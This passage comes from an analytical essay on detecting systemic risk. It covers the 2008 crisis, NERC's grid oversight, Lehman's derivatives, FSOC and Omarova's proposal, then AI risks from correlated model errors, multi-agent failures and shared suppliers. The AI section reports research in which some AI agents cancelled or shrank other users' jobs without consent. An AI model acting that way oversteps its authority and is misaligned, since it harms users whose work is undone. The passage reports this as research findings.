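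The majority also described a failure to act more than a failure to detect. It rejected the excuse that regulators lacked power, writing that they had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". It listed warning signs that officials had ignored, such as the growth of risky lending and overnight borrowing. But it also found that senior officials had not recognised that a fall in house prices could threaten the whole financial system. This failure of detection helps to explain why they didn't act on the signs they could see.

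In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of the four Republican members (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas) replied with a list of ten causes. They accepted that ineffective supervision had contributed to some failures, including AIG's, but thought it too simple to say that too little regulation had caused the crisis. House prices had also soared in Britain, Spain and Ireland, and large firms had failed across Europe, often under stricter rules than America's.

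This is a good argument against blaming anything peculiar to American supervision, including its reliance on SROs, but a weaker one against blaming supervision in general. Britain's Financial Services Authority also concentrated on individual firms, and if supervisors in many countries made the same mistake, we can't work out what it cost by comparing those countries.

Two of the ten causes were dangers that firm-by-firm inspection tends to miss. Many institutions had built up large amounts of housing risk that would go bad at the same time, and unconnected firms failed together because they had made the same bet. The dissenters therefore agreed with much of the case for watching the whole system, though they doubted that more regulation would have prevented the crisis.

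Peter Wallison, the fourth Republican, dissented alone. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he complained that the majority had produced a narrative instead of an explanation. He blamed American housing policy, but every other member rejected the claim that this was the only relevant cause, according to HuffPost's *Non-Partisan FCIC Report Draws Partisan Dissent*. According to a separate article by Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, the theory is that the government inflated the housing bubble, mainly through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

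If Wallison was right, very little of the cost was due to supervisors, since they did not make housing policy. But the housing booms abroad are hard to explain on his account. Even if government policy produced the bad mortgages, a supervisor could still have asked which firms held them and how those firms had paid for them.

### Can anyone assign a share to missed detection?

Thomas later told Congress that the ten causes were "individually necessary and together sufficient" for the crisis. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so the entire cost would be due to each one, and the ten shares would add up to 1,000 percent. On this view, the question of what percentage of the damage was due to supervision has no good answer.

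A more useful question is how much smaller the expected damage would have been if somebody had had the job of looking for systemic risk. The answer depends on the chance that this supervisor would have seen the danger, the chance that anyone would have acted on the warning, and the share of the damage that action would have prevented. With invented numbers and a crisis that costs $10 trillion:

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
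|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the danger | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that someone acts in time | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the damage prevented | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the total cost saved, on average | 20% | 0.2% |
| **Expected saving** | **$2 trillion** | **$20 billion** |

The two answers differ by a factor of a hundred, so they depend far more on these judgements than on whether the crisis cost $6 trillion or $14 trillion. There is some reason to share the sceptic's doubt that a supervisor would have acted, since SEC staff identified the main risks at Bear Stearns in 2006 and did not press the firm to reduce them. An SRO would probably also have prevented only a small share of the damage, because it could restrain only brokers. It might have prevented more if its warning had persuaded the Federal Reserve to act.

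### What the cost figures can support

Even the sceptic's $20 billion would pay for a lot of supervision. Kelly's *Cost of Financial Crisis Tops $22 Trillion* quotes GAO making a similar point about the Dodd-Frank Act. If a future crisis would cost trillions, the Act would be worth its expected cost if it lowered the probability of a crisis by "only a small percent".

If a crisis costs $5.7 trillion, the $1 billion-a-year monitoring programme imagined earlier would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a crisis by about 0.018 percentage points. If a crisis costs $21 trillion, a cut of about 0.005 points is enough. Both reductions are small, so an argument for spending more on detection doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the cost.

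But almost any proposal would pass this test if its supporters could assume that it worked. A programme that never changes anyone's behaviour wastes money however expensive crises are. The test also leaves out the cost of false alarms. American output in 2007 was about $15 trillion. If a mistaken warning led regulators to restrict lending and this lowered output by 0.1 percent for a year, the loss would be $15 billion, or fifteen years of the programme's budget.

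The totals are also no reason to prefer a public agency to an SRO, because both failed to foresee the crisis and its cost did not depend on which kind of body missed it. But they do strengthen the case against letting an industry set its own budget for detection, because they show how large the losses to outsiders can be. Even the lowest Dallas estimate, $6 trillion, is more than 4,000 times FINRA's budgeted operating revenue for 2025.

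## Have bodies charged with watching a whole system done better?

Before 2008 no securities SRO had a duty to look for systemic risk, so their record can't show whether an SRO with that duty would find it. The electricity industry is a better test. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the SRO for the companies that run the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. Unlike FINRA, NERC must by law assess the whole system.

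The grid can also fail in a way that resembles a financial crisis. When one power line shuts down, its load moves at once to other lines. If that overloads them, they shut down too, and people can lose power hundreds of miles from the original fault.

### How the 2003 blackout made grid rules binding

Utilities set up NERC in 1968, after a large blackout in the Northeast, and for almost four decades its standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without its operators noticing. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees the company had let grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The regional coordinator, whose job was to monitor the grid across companies, also had software trouble and did not see the problem in time. Soon after four o'clock another line shut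 down, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power.

A joint inquiry by the two governments found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, which NERC had no legal power to enforce. The inquiry's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in August 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC on 20 July 2006, according to NERC, and the first binding standards took effect a year later.

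Section 215 (U.S. Code, *Electric reliability*, 2014) resembles FINRA's statute in many ways. NERC must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, but must give them fair representation when it chooses directors. It can fine a company that breaks a standard, and FERC can review the fine. FERC approves each standard and can order NERC to write one on a particular subject.

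NERC has two duties that FINRA does not. Section 215(g) requires it to periodically assess the "reliability and adequacy" of the North American grid. It must also divide its charges fairly among "end users", so the people who would suffer in a blackout ultimately pay to prevent one. When outsiders fund an SRO in this way, it has less reason to spend too little on the dangers they face.

### How NERC assesses the grid

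NERC publishes a ten-year assessment every year, along with shorter ones for each summer and winter. It combines forecasts of demand and supply from across the continent. One basic measure is the reserve margin, the amount by which a region's generating capacity exceeds its expected peak demand. NERC also uses probability studies and judges their results partly against a common industry standard that a region should run short on no more than one day in ten years (Moura and Hegerle, 2026, *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*).

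A simple example shows why the reserve margin is not enough. Suppose a region has 100 one-gigawatt power plants and expects peak demand of 80 gigawatts. Its reserve margin is (100 − 80) ÷ 80, or 25 percent. If each plant has a 10 percent chance of being out of action, independently of the others, the chance that more than 20 are out at once is less than one in a thousand.

Now suppose 30 of the plants have the same kind of exposed pipe, which freezes on a very cold night. All 30 stop together and about seven of the other 70 are out as usual, so the region has only 63 gigawatts. The reserve margin is 25 percent in both cases. As with Crockett's two banks, inspecting each plant separately would not reveal the difference.

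### The warning that Texas did not heed

In February 2011 a cold spell froze power plants in Texas, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut off about 3.2 million customers. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated together and found that plants had failed in much the same way in 1989, and that many owners had not kept up the protections recommended then. Their report in August 2011 advised owners to insulate equipment, install heaters and check both before each winter. NERC turned this advice into a voluntary guideline.

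Ten years later, in February 2021, a longer and colder storm hit Texas. ERCOT ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, the largest controlled cut in American history according to Power Magazine, and came within about five minutes of losing the whole Texas grid. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and state officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Release Final Texas Storm Report* says the official inquiry highlighted electricity and gas companies' failure to prepare for cold.

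Part of the damage came from links between the gas and electricity industries. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and many had not told their utilities that they were critical. When the utilities cut their power, gas production fell, which left some power plants without fuel and forced further cuts. According to Goggin (2026), an energy consultant who testified to Congress, gas-fired power plants accounted for 55 percent of the unplanned losses of generating capacity in that storm, the same share as in the cold wave of 2014.

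The limits on NERC's authority explain only part of the failure. Section 215 restricts its standards to the electricity grid, so it had no authority over gas producers. But NERC could have proposed a binding cold-weather standard for power plants at any time after 2011, and FERC could have ordered one. Companies in the industry vote on NERC's draft standards, which makes NERC slow to impose costs on them. The first binding cold-weather rules took effect in April 2023, almost twelve years after the 2011 advice.

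NERC had therefore identified the danger, the equipment at fault and the remedy a decade before people died. No securities regulator diagnosed the risks nearly as fully before 2008. But NERC's warning protected few people because it relied on persuasion when it could have sought a binding rule.

### What changed after the rules became binding

The evidence since then is moderately encouraging. In December 2022, before the new rules took effect, a storm knocked out 90,500 megawatts of generation at once in the eastern half of the continent, and operators in the Southeast cut off 5,400 megawatts of demand. In the cold weather of January 2025, unplanned outages peaked at 71,022 megawatts across the eastern and Texas grids, but operators made no such cuts. They also made none during Fern, another severe storm, in early 2026. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that Texas did not even need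 to ask customers to save electricity.

Accounts of the 2026 storms differ in emphasis. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) credits better preparation and transfers of power between regions. FERC, announcing its joint review with NERC, said outages were comparable with those of January 2025 and an improvement on earlier storms. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, called the episode a near miss. Because storms differ, these comparisons can't show how much the rules helped. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) found that plants performed about as well in the winter of 2024 to 2025 as they had historically.

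NERC continues to warn of risks to the grid. In November 2026 it reported that most generators had prepared for extreme cold, but Robb said the grid still faced serious winter risks (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*). Its assessment for the coming winter found the grid in better shape than a year earlier, but warned that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short if extreme weather coincided with pipeline or power line problems (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

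The latest ten-year assessment, published in January 2026, is more worrying. It found that 13 of 23 areas faced an elevated or high risk of shortages within five years (Power Magazine). The high-risk areas include Texas and the large regional grids of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic. NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts, or 24 percent, in ten years, mostly because of new data centres (Utility Dive).

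This forecast could easily change again, because it has quadrupled in three years. A summary of NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* shows that the same ten-year forecast was 55 gigawatts in 2022, 80 in 2023 and 132 in 2024. Grid Strategies' *Preliminary Review of Seasonal Capacity Supply in NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* also notes that the assessment captures one moment, and that many new sources of supply are under development.

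Even if NERC is right about the shortage, it can do little about it directly, because Section 215 expressly denies both NERC and FERC the power to order new power plants or lines. NERC can only tell utilities, states and Congress what it expects. In March, for example, Robb said in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026) that demand was growing faster than supply.

NERC can act faster on a danger that comes from how existing equipment behaves. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup supplies at once, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Switching protects each data centre, but a sudden loss of demand can destabilise the grid as badly as a sudden loss of supply. NERC investigated and later issued its most serious level of alert, which requires action on such losses, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline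 on Reliability*. Crockett had described this kind of danger in banking, and NERC acted on it without waiting for a large blackout.

### The records of Lehman's credit derivatives

Some industry-owned bodies in finance hold records covering much of a system because their ordinary business requires them, even though nobody has told these bodies to watch the system. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), for example, belongs to the banks and brokers that use it and settles most American securities trades. Its clearing subsidiaries are legally SROs. In 2006 DTCC also began a central electronic register of credit default swaps.

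Lehman's bankruptcy triggered payment on every credit default swap on its debt. By some estimates, the swaps covered as much as $400 billion of debt, and an auction on 10 October 2008 valued Lehman's bonds at less than 9 cents on the dollar. Sellers of protection therefore owed more than 91 cents for each dollar covered, and investors feared the total would reach hundreds of billions of dollars and bankrupt more firms.

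DTCC's register showed that the fear was misplaced. It contained contracts covering $72 billion of Lehman debt, but most firms had both bought and sold protection. If Bank A sells $10 billion of protection to Bank B, B sells $10 billion to Bank C, and C sells $9 billion to A, the contracts total $29 billion. But B's purchases and sales cancel out, A has sold only $1 billion more than it bought, and C has bought $1 billion more than it sold. If protection pays 91 cents on the dollar, the only net payment is $0.91 billion from A to C. When firms settled the Lehman contracts on 21 October, the net payments came to about $5.2 billion.

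No examiner at a single bank could have produced that number. But DTCC didn't publish its first estimate until almost four weeks after Lehman failed, even though it already held most of the information. Nobody had given DTCC the job of reporting the size of the exposures to the public or a regulator before a panic.

The register also left out many customised contracts, including the kind that ruined AIG. A small net total is reassuring only if every firm in the chain pays. If A had failed in the example, B would still have owed C the full amount on their contract while receiving little from A.

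### How LCH closed out Lehman's swaps

A clearing house records trades and guarantees them. When two banks agree a swap and clear it, the clearing house becomes the counterparty to each, so neither loses money if the other fails. It protects itself by collecting collateral, called margin, from every member. If a failed member's margin does not cover the losses, the clearing house uses a fund to which all members contribute.

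LCH, a London clearing house then owned mostly by its users, had cleared about 66,000 interest rate swaps for Lehman, with a face value of $9 trillion. The parties to these swaps exchange only interest payments, fixed for variable, so the sums at risk were far smaller than the face value, but they changed whenever interest rates moved. LCH declared Lehman in default on 15 September 2008. Traders on loan from member banks helped it make offsetting trades to limit losses from further rate changes. LCH then divided the swaps by currency and auctioned them to the other members. It finished within three weeks, using about a third of Lehman's margin, and no other member lost money.

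LCH's handling of Lehman's default was the industry's most successful effort to protect itself in the crisis. LCH had complete records of the trades it had cleared and the power to act on them. Its members had a strong reason to help because they would have shared any loss beyond Lehman's margin.

Such a loss occurred in 2018, when one Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm and the other members lost €107 million.

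LCH's purpose, though, was to protect itself and its members, and measures that protect a clearing house can hurt everyone else. When markets fell in March 2020, clearing houses around the world demanded roughly $300 billion more in initial margin. Each had good reason to do so, but together they drained cash from firms that were already short of it. A clearing house also sees only the trades it clears, so LCH would not have known how Lehman funded its mortgages.

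### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created two public bodies to watch the whole financial system. One of them, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, is chaired by the Treasury Secretary and has ten voting members, including the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the other main federal financial regulators. Its duties are to identify risks to financial stability, respond to emerging threats and discourage firms from expecting a rescue. It can put a large non-bank company, such as an insurer, under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, agree. Otherwise it mostly makes recommendations, which agencies can reject.

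The Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, supplies the council with data. It can set reporting standards for firms, collect information from them and, if necessary, subpoena it. Fees on the largest banking groups pay for the office, so it is a kind of industry-funded supervisor, but it has a duty to the whole system.

On paper, this pair meets three of the four conditions of detection much better than any SRO did in 2008 and partly meets the fourth, but its record is mixed.

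The council saw a weakness in money market funds, whose investors had run in 2008, and in 2012 it pressed a reluctant SEC to reform them. In 2014 the SEC allowed funds to charge fees or block withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below a threshold. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, investors in some funds rushed to leave before the threshold was reached, so the 2014 rule probably made the run worse. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and withdrawals in 2023.

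The council was less prepared for trouble in the market for US government bonds, normally the safest in the world. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily through repos to buy bonds and profit from small differences in price. As prices swung, many sold at once, alongside foreign governments and investment funds that needed cash. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month to steady the market. The Office of Financial Research had begun collecting daily data on repos that passed through a clearing house, but not on most of the repos that hedge funds agreed privately with dealers. In 2024 it adopted a rule to collect that data too, four years after this crisis had shown the need for it and sixteen years after Bear Stearns collapsed.

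Archegos, a firm that managed one man's fortune, used derivatives with several banks to take enormous positions in a few companies' shares. Each bank knew its own contracts with Archegos but not the others', and Archegos lied to them about its holdings. When the shares fell in March 2021, the banks all had to sell the same ones and together lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. A central list of the contracts would have revealed the danger. The Dodd-Frank Act had provided for such reporting in 2010, but the SEC's rule on these derivatives did not take effect until November 2021. The banks absorbed the losses, so the episode was not a systemic event, but a supervisor with a system-wide mandate had missed a simple case of shared exposure.

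**Silicon Valley Bank, 2023.** Regulators had the relevant data before this failure. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bonds that American banks held, and on 6 March 2023 the head of the FDIC publicly put the industry's unrealised losses at $620 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had unusually large losses, and about 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. Its depositors were mostly technology companies with the same investors, who advised them to leave at the same time. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next day. The government then protected all the bank's depositors, citing the risk to the whole system. The Federal Reserve later admitted that its supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they found.

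The council can't easily overcome delays like these, because its members are also the agencies whose work it would have to criticise. The council no longer uses its strongest power, which is to put companies under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to four companies, including AIG and the insurer MetLife, but MetLife won its release in court in 2016 and the council had released the others by late 2018.

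The council's priorities also change with the government. In the late 2010s the first Trump administration planned to cut the research office's staff by about a third. The Biden administration revived a council group on hedge funds in 2021. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shifted the council's focus to economic growth and asked whether excessive regulation was itself a threat to stability. That question is legitimate, but the shift shows how much discretion a broad legal duty gives the person in charge.

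### Omarova's case for self-regulation of systemic risk

In *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, law professor Saule Omarova (2011) argued that the financial industry should take on this work itself. She agreed that existing SROs such as FINRA are the wrong bodies for it, because they manage brokers' daily conduct and protect investors. She proposed "embedded self-regulation", in which a new kind of SRO would work alongside strong public regulation, with the main purpose of preventing financial crises.

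Her main reason was that the firms designing and trading complex products see what is happening as it happens, and operate across borders that stop a national regulator. She argued that a government acting alone would always be a step behind, because each new rule gives firms a reason to invent a way round it. DTCC's register supports her point about what firms can see, but Lehman shows that a firm can hold the relevant facts without its leaders knowing them, or wanting to. Omarova herself notes that Lehman's former chief executive told Congress he could not recall ever hearing of the Repo 105 deals that hid its debts.

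Omarova's best example comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not been passed on to the operators in Pennsylvania. In December 1979 the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the plants' owners fund. The institute sets safety standards, inspects plants, investigates accidents and shares what it learns at one plant with all the others.

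The companies accepted this because each believed that another accident anywhere could close them all. Omarova calls such an industry a "community of fate". A power company can't move its reactors abroad to escape regulation, and the public was frightened enough to make the threat of closure believable.

She found that finance lacks almost all of these conditions. Its firms range from village banks to global dealers and have little in common. The harm a financial crisis does to people is harder to see than that of a nuclear accident, and nobody can close the whole financial industry. Above all, governments rescue the industry, and a bank that expects a rescue has little reason to worry about other firms' recklessness.

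Omarova therefore set out changes that might create a community of fate. The government would separate firms that deal in complex instruments such as derivatives from those that take deposits, lend and sell ordinary securities. The dealers would lose deposit insurance and emergency central bank loans, and would have to pay into a common fund to cover one another's failures. If their SRO did not control the risks, the government would ban certain products or insist on approving each one in advance. A public agency would inspect the SRO, and an independent council of experts would publish reports on both.

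### Would it work?

The nuclear institute's record supports the idea that self-regulation needs a powerful government behind it. The institute recognised early that management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a problem, and for years it urged the owner to improve, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's public regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

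Omarova acknowledges that nuclear safety is also an easier problem than financial stability in one respect. An accident depends mainly on how one company runs one plant, so a careful inspector can prevent it by visiting that plant, whereas a financial crisis can begin with patterns that no single firm controls. The institute looks for faults that plants share, but one reactor's failure doesn't physically cause another's.

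Her common fund gives members a good reason to watch each other, but it follows from Wagner's model that the fund is weakest when several members with similar holdings fail together, which is the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. Suppose twenty dealers each pay in $1 billion. If one fails with losses of $12 billion, the fund can cover them. If four dealers with similar holdings fail together, the losses are $48 billion and the fund is $28 billion short. The sixteen survivors must then find $1.75 billion each in the middle of a crisis, when their own similar holdings have also lost value.

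Omarova raises other objections herself. Dealers profit from knowing things their competitors don't, so they will resist sharing information. A small group of similar firms could more easily dominate its regulator. The threat to ban products may not be credible if firms can move abroad or politicians lack the will to carry it out. Risk also builds in good times, when an industry is least inclined to restrain itself. She concedes that all of her measures might fail, and leaves open how the new SRO would be organised.

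The strongest of these objections is that a promise never to rescue the dealers is hard to believe if their failure would still wreck the economy, and without that belief there is no community of fate. For example, clearing houses come closest to her common fund, yet Dodd-Frank allows the Federal Reserve to lend to the most important of them in an emergency.

### Form and mandate

| Body | Mandate | Reach | Data | Power to act |
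|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | Legal duty to assess the whole grid | The electricity grid, but not gas supply | Combined across the continent | Binding standards, but cannot order new plants or lines |
| DTCC's swap register | None | Most standard credit default swaps | Combined across dealers | None |
| LCH | To protect itself and its members | Members' cleared trades | Complete for those trades | Strong, through margin and auctions |
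| Oversight Council and research office | Legal duty to watch the whole financial system | Broad, through member agencies | Broad powers, slow to fill gaps | Mostly recommendations |
| Nuclear institute | Plant safety, chosen by the industry | All American commercial nuclear plants | Shared among plants | Pressure from peers, with a public regulator behind it |
| Omarova's proposed SRO | Prevention of financial crises | Dealers in complex instruments | Firms' own data, if they share it | Common rules, with a threat of bans behind them |

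A private organisation can detect risks across a whole system. NERC is an SRO, and it has given more precise warnings about the grid than the public council has given about finance. This is partly because its task is easier. Engineers can count power plants and know how cold affects them, whereas investors hide their positions and change their behaviour when they learn that someone is watching. But it is also because NERC is legally required to assess the grid every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The securities SROs did not review auction-rate securities in this way.

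A duty to watch the whole system did not by itself make either kind of body act. Texas had ten years' notice that its power plants could freeze, and the losses on American banks' bonds were public before Silicon Valley Bank failed. In both cases, someone had the authority to demand a remedy but had not used it. The record of NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electric grid, improved after its cold-weather advice became a binding rule. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations got the changes it wanted at the Peach Bottom plant only after the government had shut the plant down.

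## What risks in AI would a model-by-model examiner miss?

"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in AI law than in finance. Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the European market, because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, rights or society. Regulators presume that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than a set amount of computation, according to the European Commission's text of recital 111.

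The definition also requires that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", for example when a flaw in one model passes into thousands of products. But Article 51 of the Act classifies models one at a time, so a danger that five moderately capable models create together may fall outside it. For finance, the IMF, BIS and FSB defined systemic risk by the damage to the system, whichever firms cause it.

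Testing before release suits the kind of danger the Act describes. Suppose a new model can guide an untrained person through the steps of making a dangerous virus. The developer can give volunteers a harmless version of the task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. If the model helps too much, the developer can add filters or decide not to release it.

Suppose that 500 companies use AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, to manage their cash. Each agent moves its company's deposits when it reads bad news about a bank. A tester who shows the model a worrying report will see it make a prudent transfer. But if all 500 agents read the same report at the same time, they could within minutes start a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank. To foresee this, the tester would need to know how many companies use such agents, how much they keep at each bank, and how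 rival developers' models would respond to the same news.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two AI models with the same score may get the same questions wrong or different ones, much as the two banks that look equally safe may fail together or separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

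On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so when two models were both wrong, random guessing would lead them to the same answer a third of the time. On average, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On the second leaderboard, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected from random guessing.

Comparing the models with random guessing makes their mistakes look more alike than they should, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to fool many people too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. The study covers models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether the pattern still holds,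 but it gives a reason to worry that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20 percent got none. Some of these people were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. Earlier theoretical work that the paper cites also suggests that shared rankings can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from. But an examiner who tested any one of these models would see it reject three-quarters of applicants, as the firm had asked, and could not tell that the other 19 firms were rejecting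 many of the same people.

Shared mistakes also matter for safety because developers often use one model to check another. Suppose a model and its checker both get the same 15 of 100 questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 15, the checker approves nine wrong answers. If each instead chose at random among three wrong answers, it would approve five on average. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

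A supervisor who wanted to find such weaknesses would need the answers that every developer's models gave to the same questions, including the wrong ones. Total scores are not enough, since two models that each score 90 percent could share all of their mistakes or none. The supervisor would also need to learn from employers, banks and hospitals which models they rely on, because a shared mistake does little harm if hardly anyone uses the models that make it.

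### Harms from many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but get in each other's way, and collude when they cooperate at somebody else's expense. One case study is of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017. Economists have found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted it. An inspector who examined one station's software would find a program designed to increase profit, which is what its owner bought it to do. To detect the problem, the inspector would need all the stations' prices over time and a list of which software each one used.

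Agents can also do badly as a group because each one responds sensibly to the same information. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between two services, A and B. They had received a report that A was out of action, but A had since recovered and could complete six jobs, while B could complete two. The researchers sent one agent to A, where it succeeded, and then told the nine agents that still had jobs about its success.

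The news led agents to use A again. But the nine had identical instructions and could not see each other's choices, so in some runs they all chose A. The group then completed six jobs, but could have completed eight if two agents had gone to B. Even if each agent had chosen A at random with 81 percent probability, the group would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. A tester who watched one agent would have seen it read the evidence correctly and act on it.

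In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested the more common situation in which each agent works for a different person. They built 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce, and compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone. They tested up to five models. The table gives results for teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other.

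| What the users share | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

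In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings. A single agent honoured one user's special request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as a team of agents did.

The causes varied. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a supervisor who looked only at the group's output would have missed the people whose work another agent had cancelled.

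Some of the failures had causes outside the models. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. The researchers then changed the ordering platform so that an agent could not check out with unread messages. With this change, 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before now succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran the same scenarios without it. An examiner of models would not normally inspect the platform.

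These are modest harms in artificial scenarios, and many of them had simple remedies. In the clinic, for example, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 percent, higher than the single agent's. A developer could also run tests like these before releasing a model, so an examiner could require them. They would take a lot of computing, since running 74 of the scenarios once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

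Paliskara and colleagues report results for one model at a time, but the agents on a real booking platform will come from several developers. Testing them together requires access to all the developers' models. Investigating a real failure requires each developer's record of what its agents saw and did, with common timestamps and a way to tell which agents took part in the same event. A developer investigating alone would find that its agent had followed its user's instructions.

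### Shared suppliers

Andrew Bailey, FSB chair and governor of the Bank of England, warned of a different kind of shared weakness in a letter to the G20 that the FSB (2026) published on 31 August. His most immediate concern was that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. He added that finance's reliance on a few technology providers could undermine confidence across the whole market, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

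An examiner who inspects banks one by one can easily miss a shortage of backup capacity. Suppose three companies supply the AI models that a country's banks use to screen payments for fraud. Each supplier handles 100 million checks a day and has room for another 20 million. Every bank has a contract with a second supplier, so every bank's emergency plan passes inspection. If one supplier fails, its customers need 100 million checks a day, but the other two can provide only 40 million. Like the plans of the twenty firms that each intended to sell $18 million of securities, the banks' plans fail when they all use them at once. If all three suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, one fault there could leave the banks with no fraud checks from any of them.

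Software may develop a similar dependence. Paliskara and colleagues cite a forecast that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would write more than 20 percent of the public code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, by the end of 2026. If one tool tends to repeat a security flaw, that flaw could then spread through thousands of unrelated programs.

The suppliers are also linked financially. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, reports that Bailey's letter drew attention to growing cross-investment between AI companies and large technology firms. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. Testing the developer's models would not reveal that, if the developer failed, the chip maker would lose both its investment and a large customer.

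A supervisor would need to know who supplies each important user of AI, who supplies those suppliers, how much spare capacity each has, and what debts and shareholdings link the companies. Authorities have little of this information. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB said in October 2025 that dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets were among the AI risks hardest to monitor, partly because data were scarce. Bailey is well placed to warn of the danger, but his two-page letter does not estimate its size.

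FINRA has also described AI as a threat to financial stability, as have the FSB and Canada's banking regulator, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026).

### Competition between developers

Competition can lead every developer to take less care than it would like. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to test a new model for three more months. The extra testing would make the model one percentage point less likely to cause a disaster. A disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, but the developer responsible would bear only $50 billion of that, so the extra testing is worth $0.5 billion to each developer. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion of business to the other. The table shows one developer's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with neither testing for longer.

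| | Rival tests for longer | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests for longer** | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Developer does not** | +2.0 | 0 |

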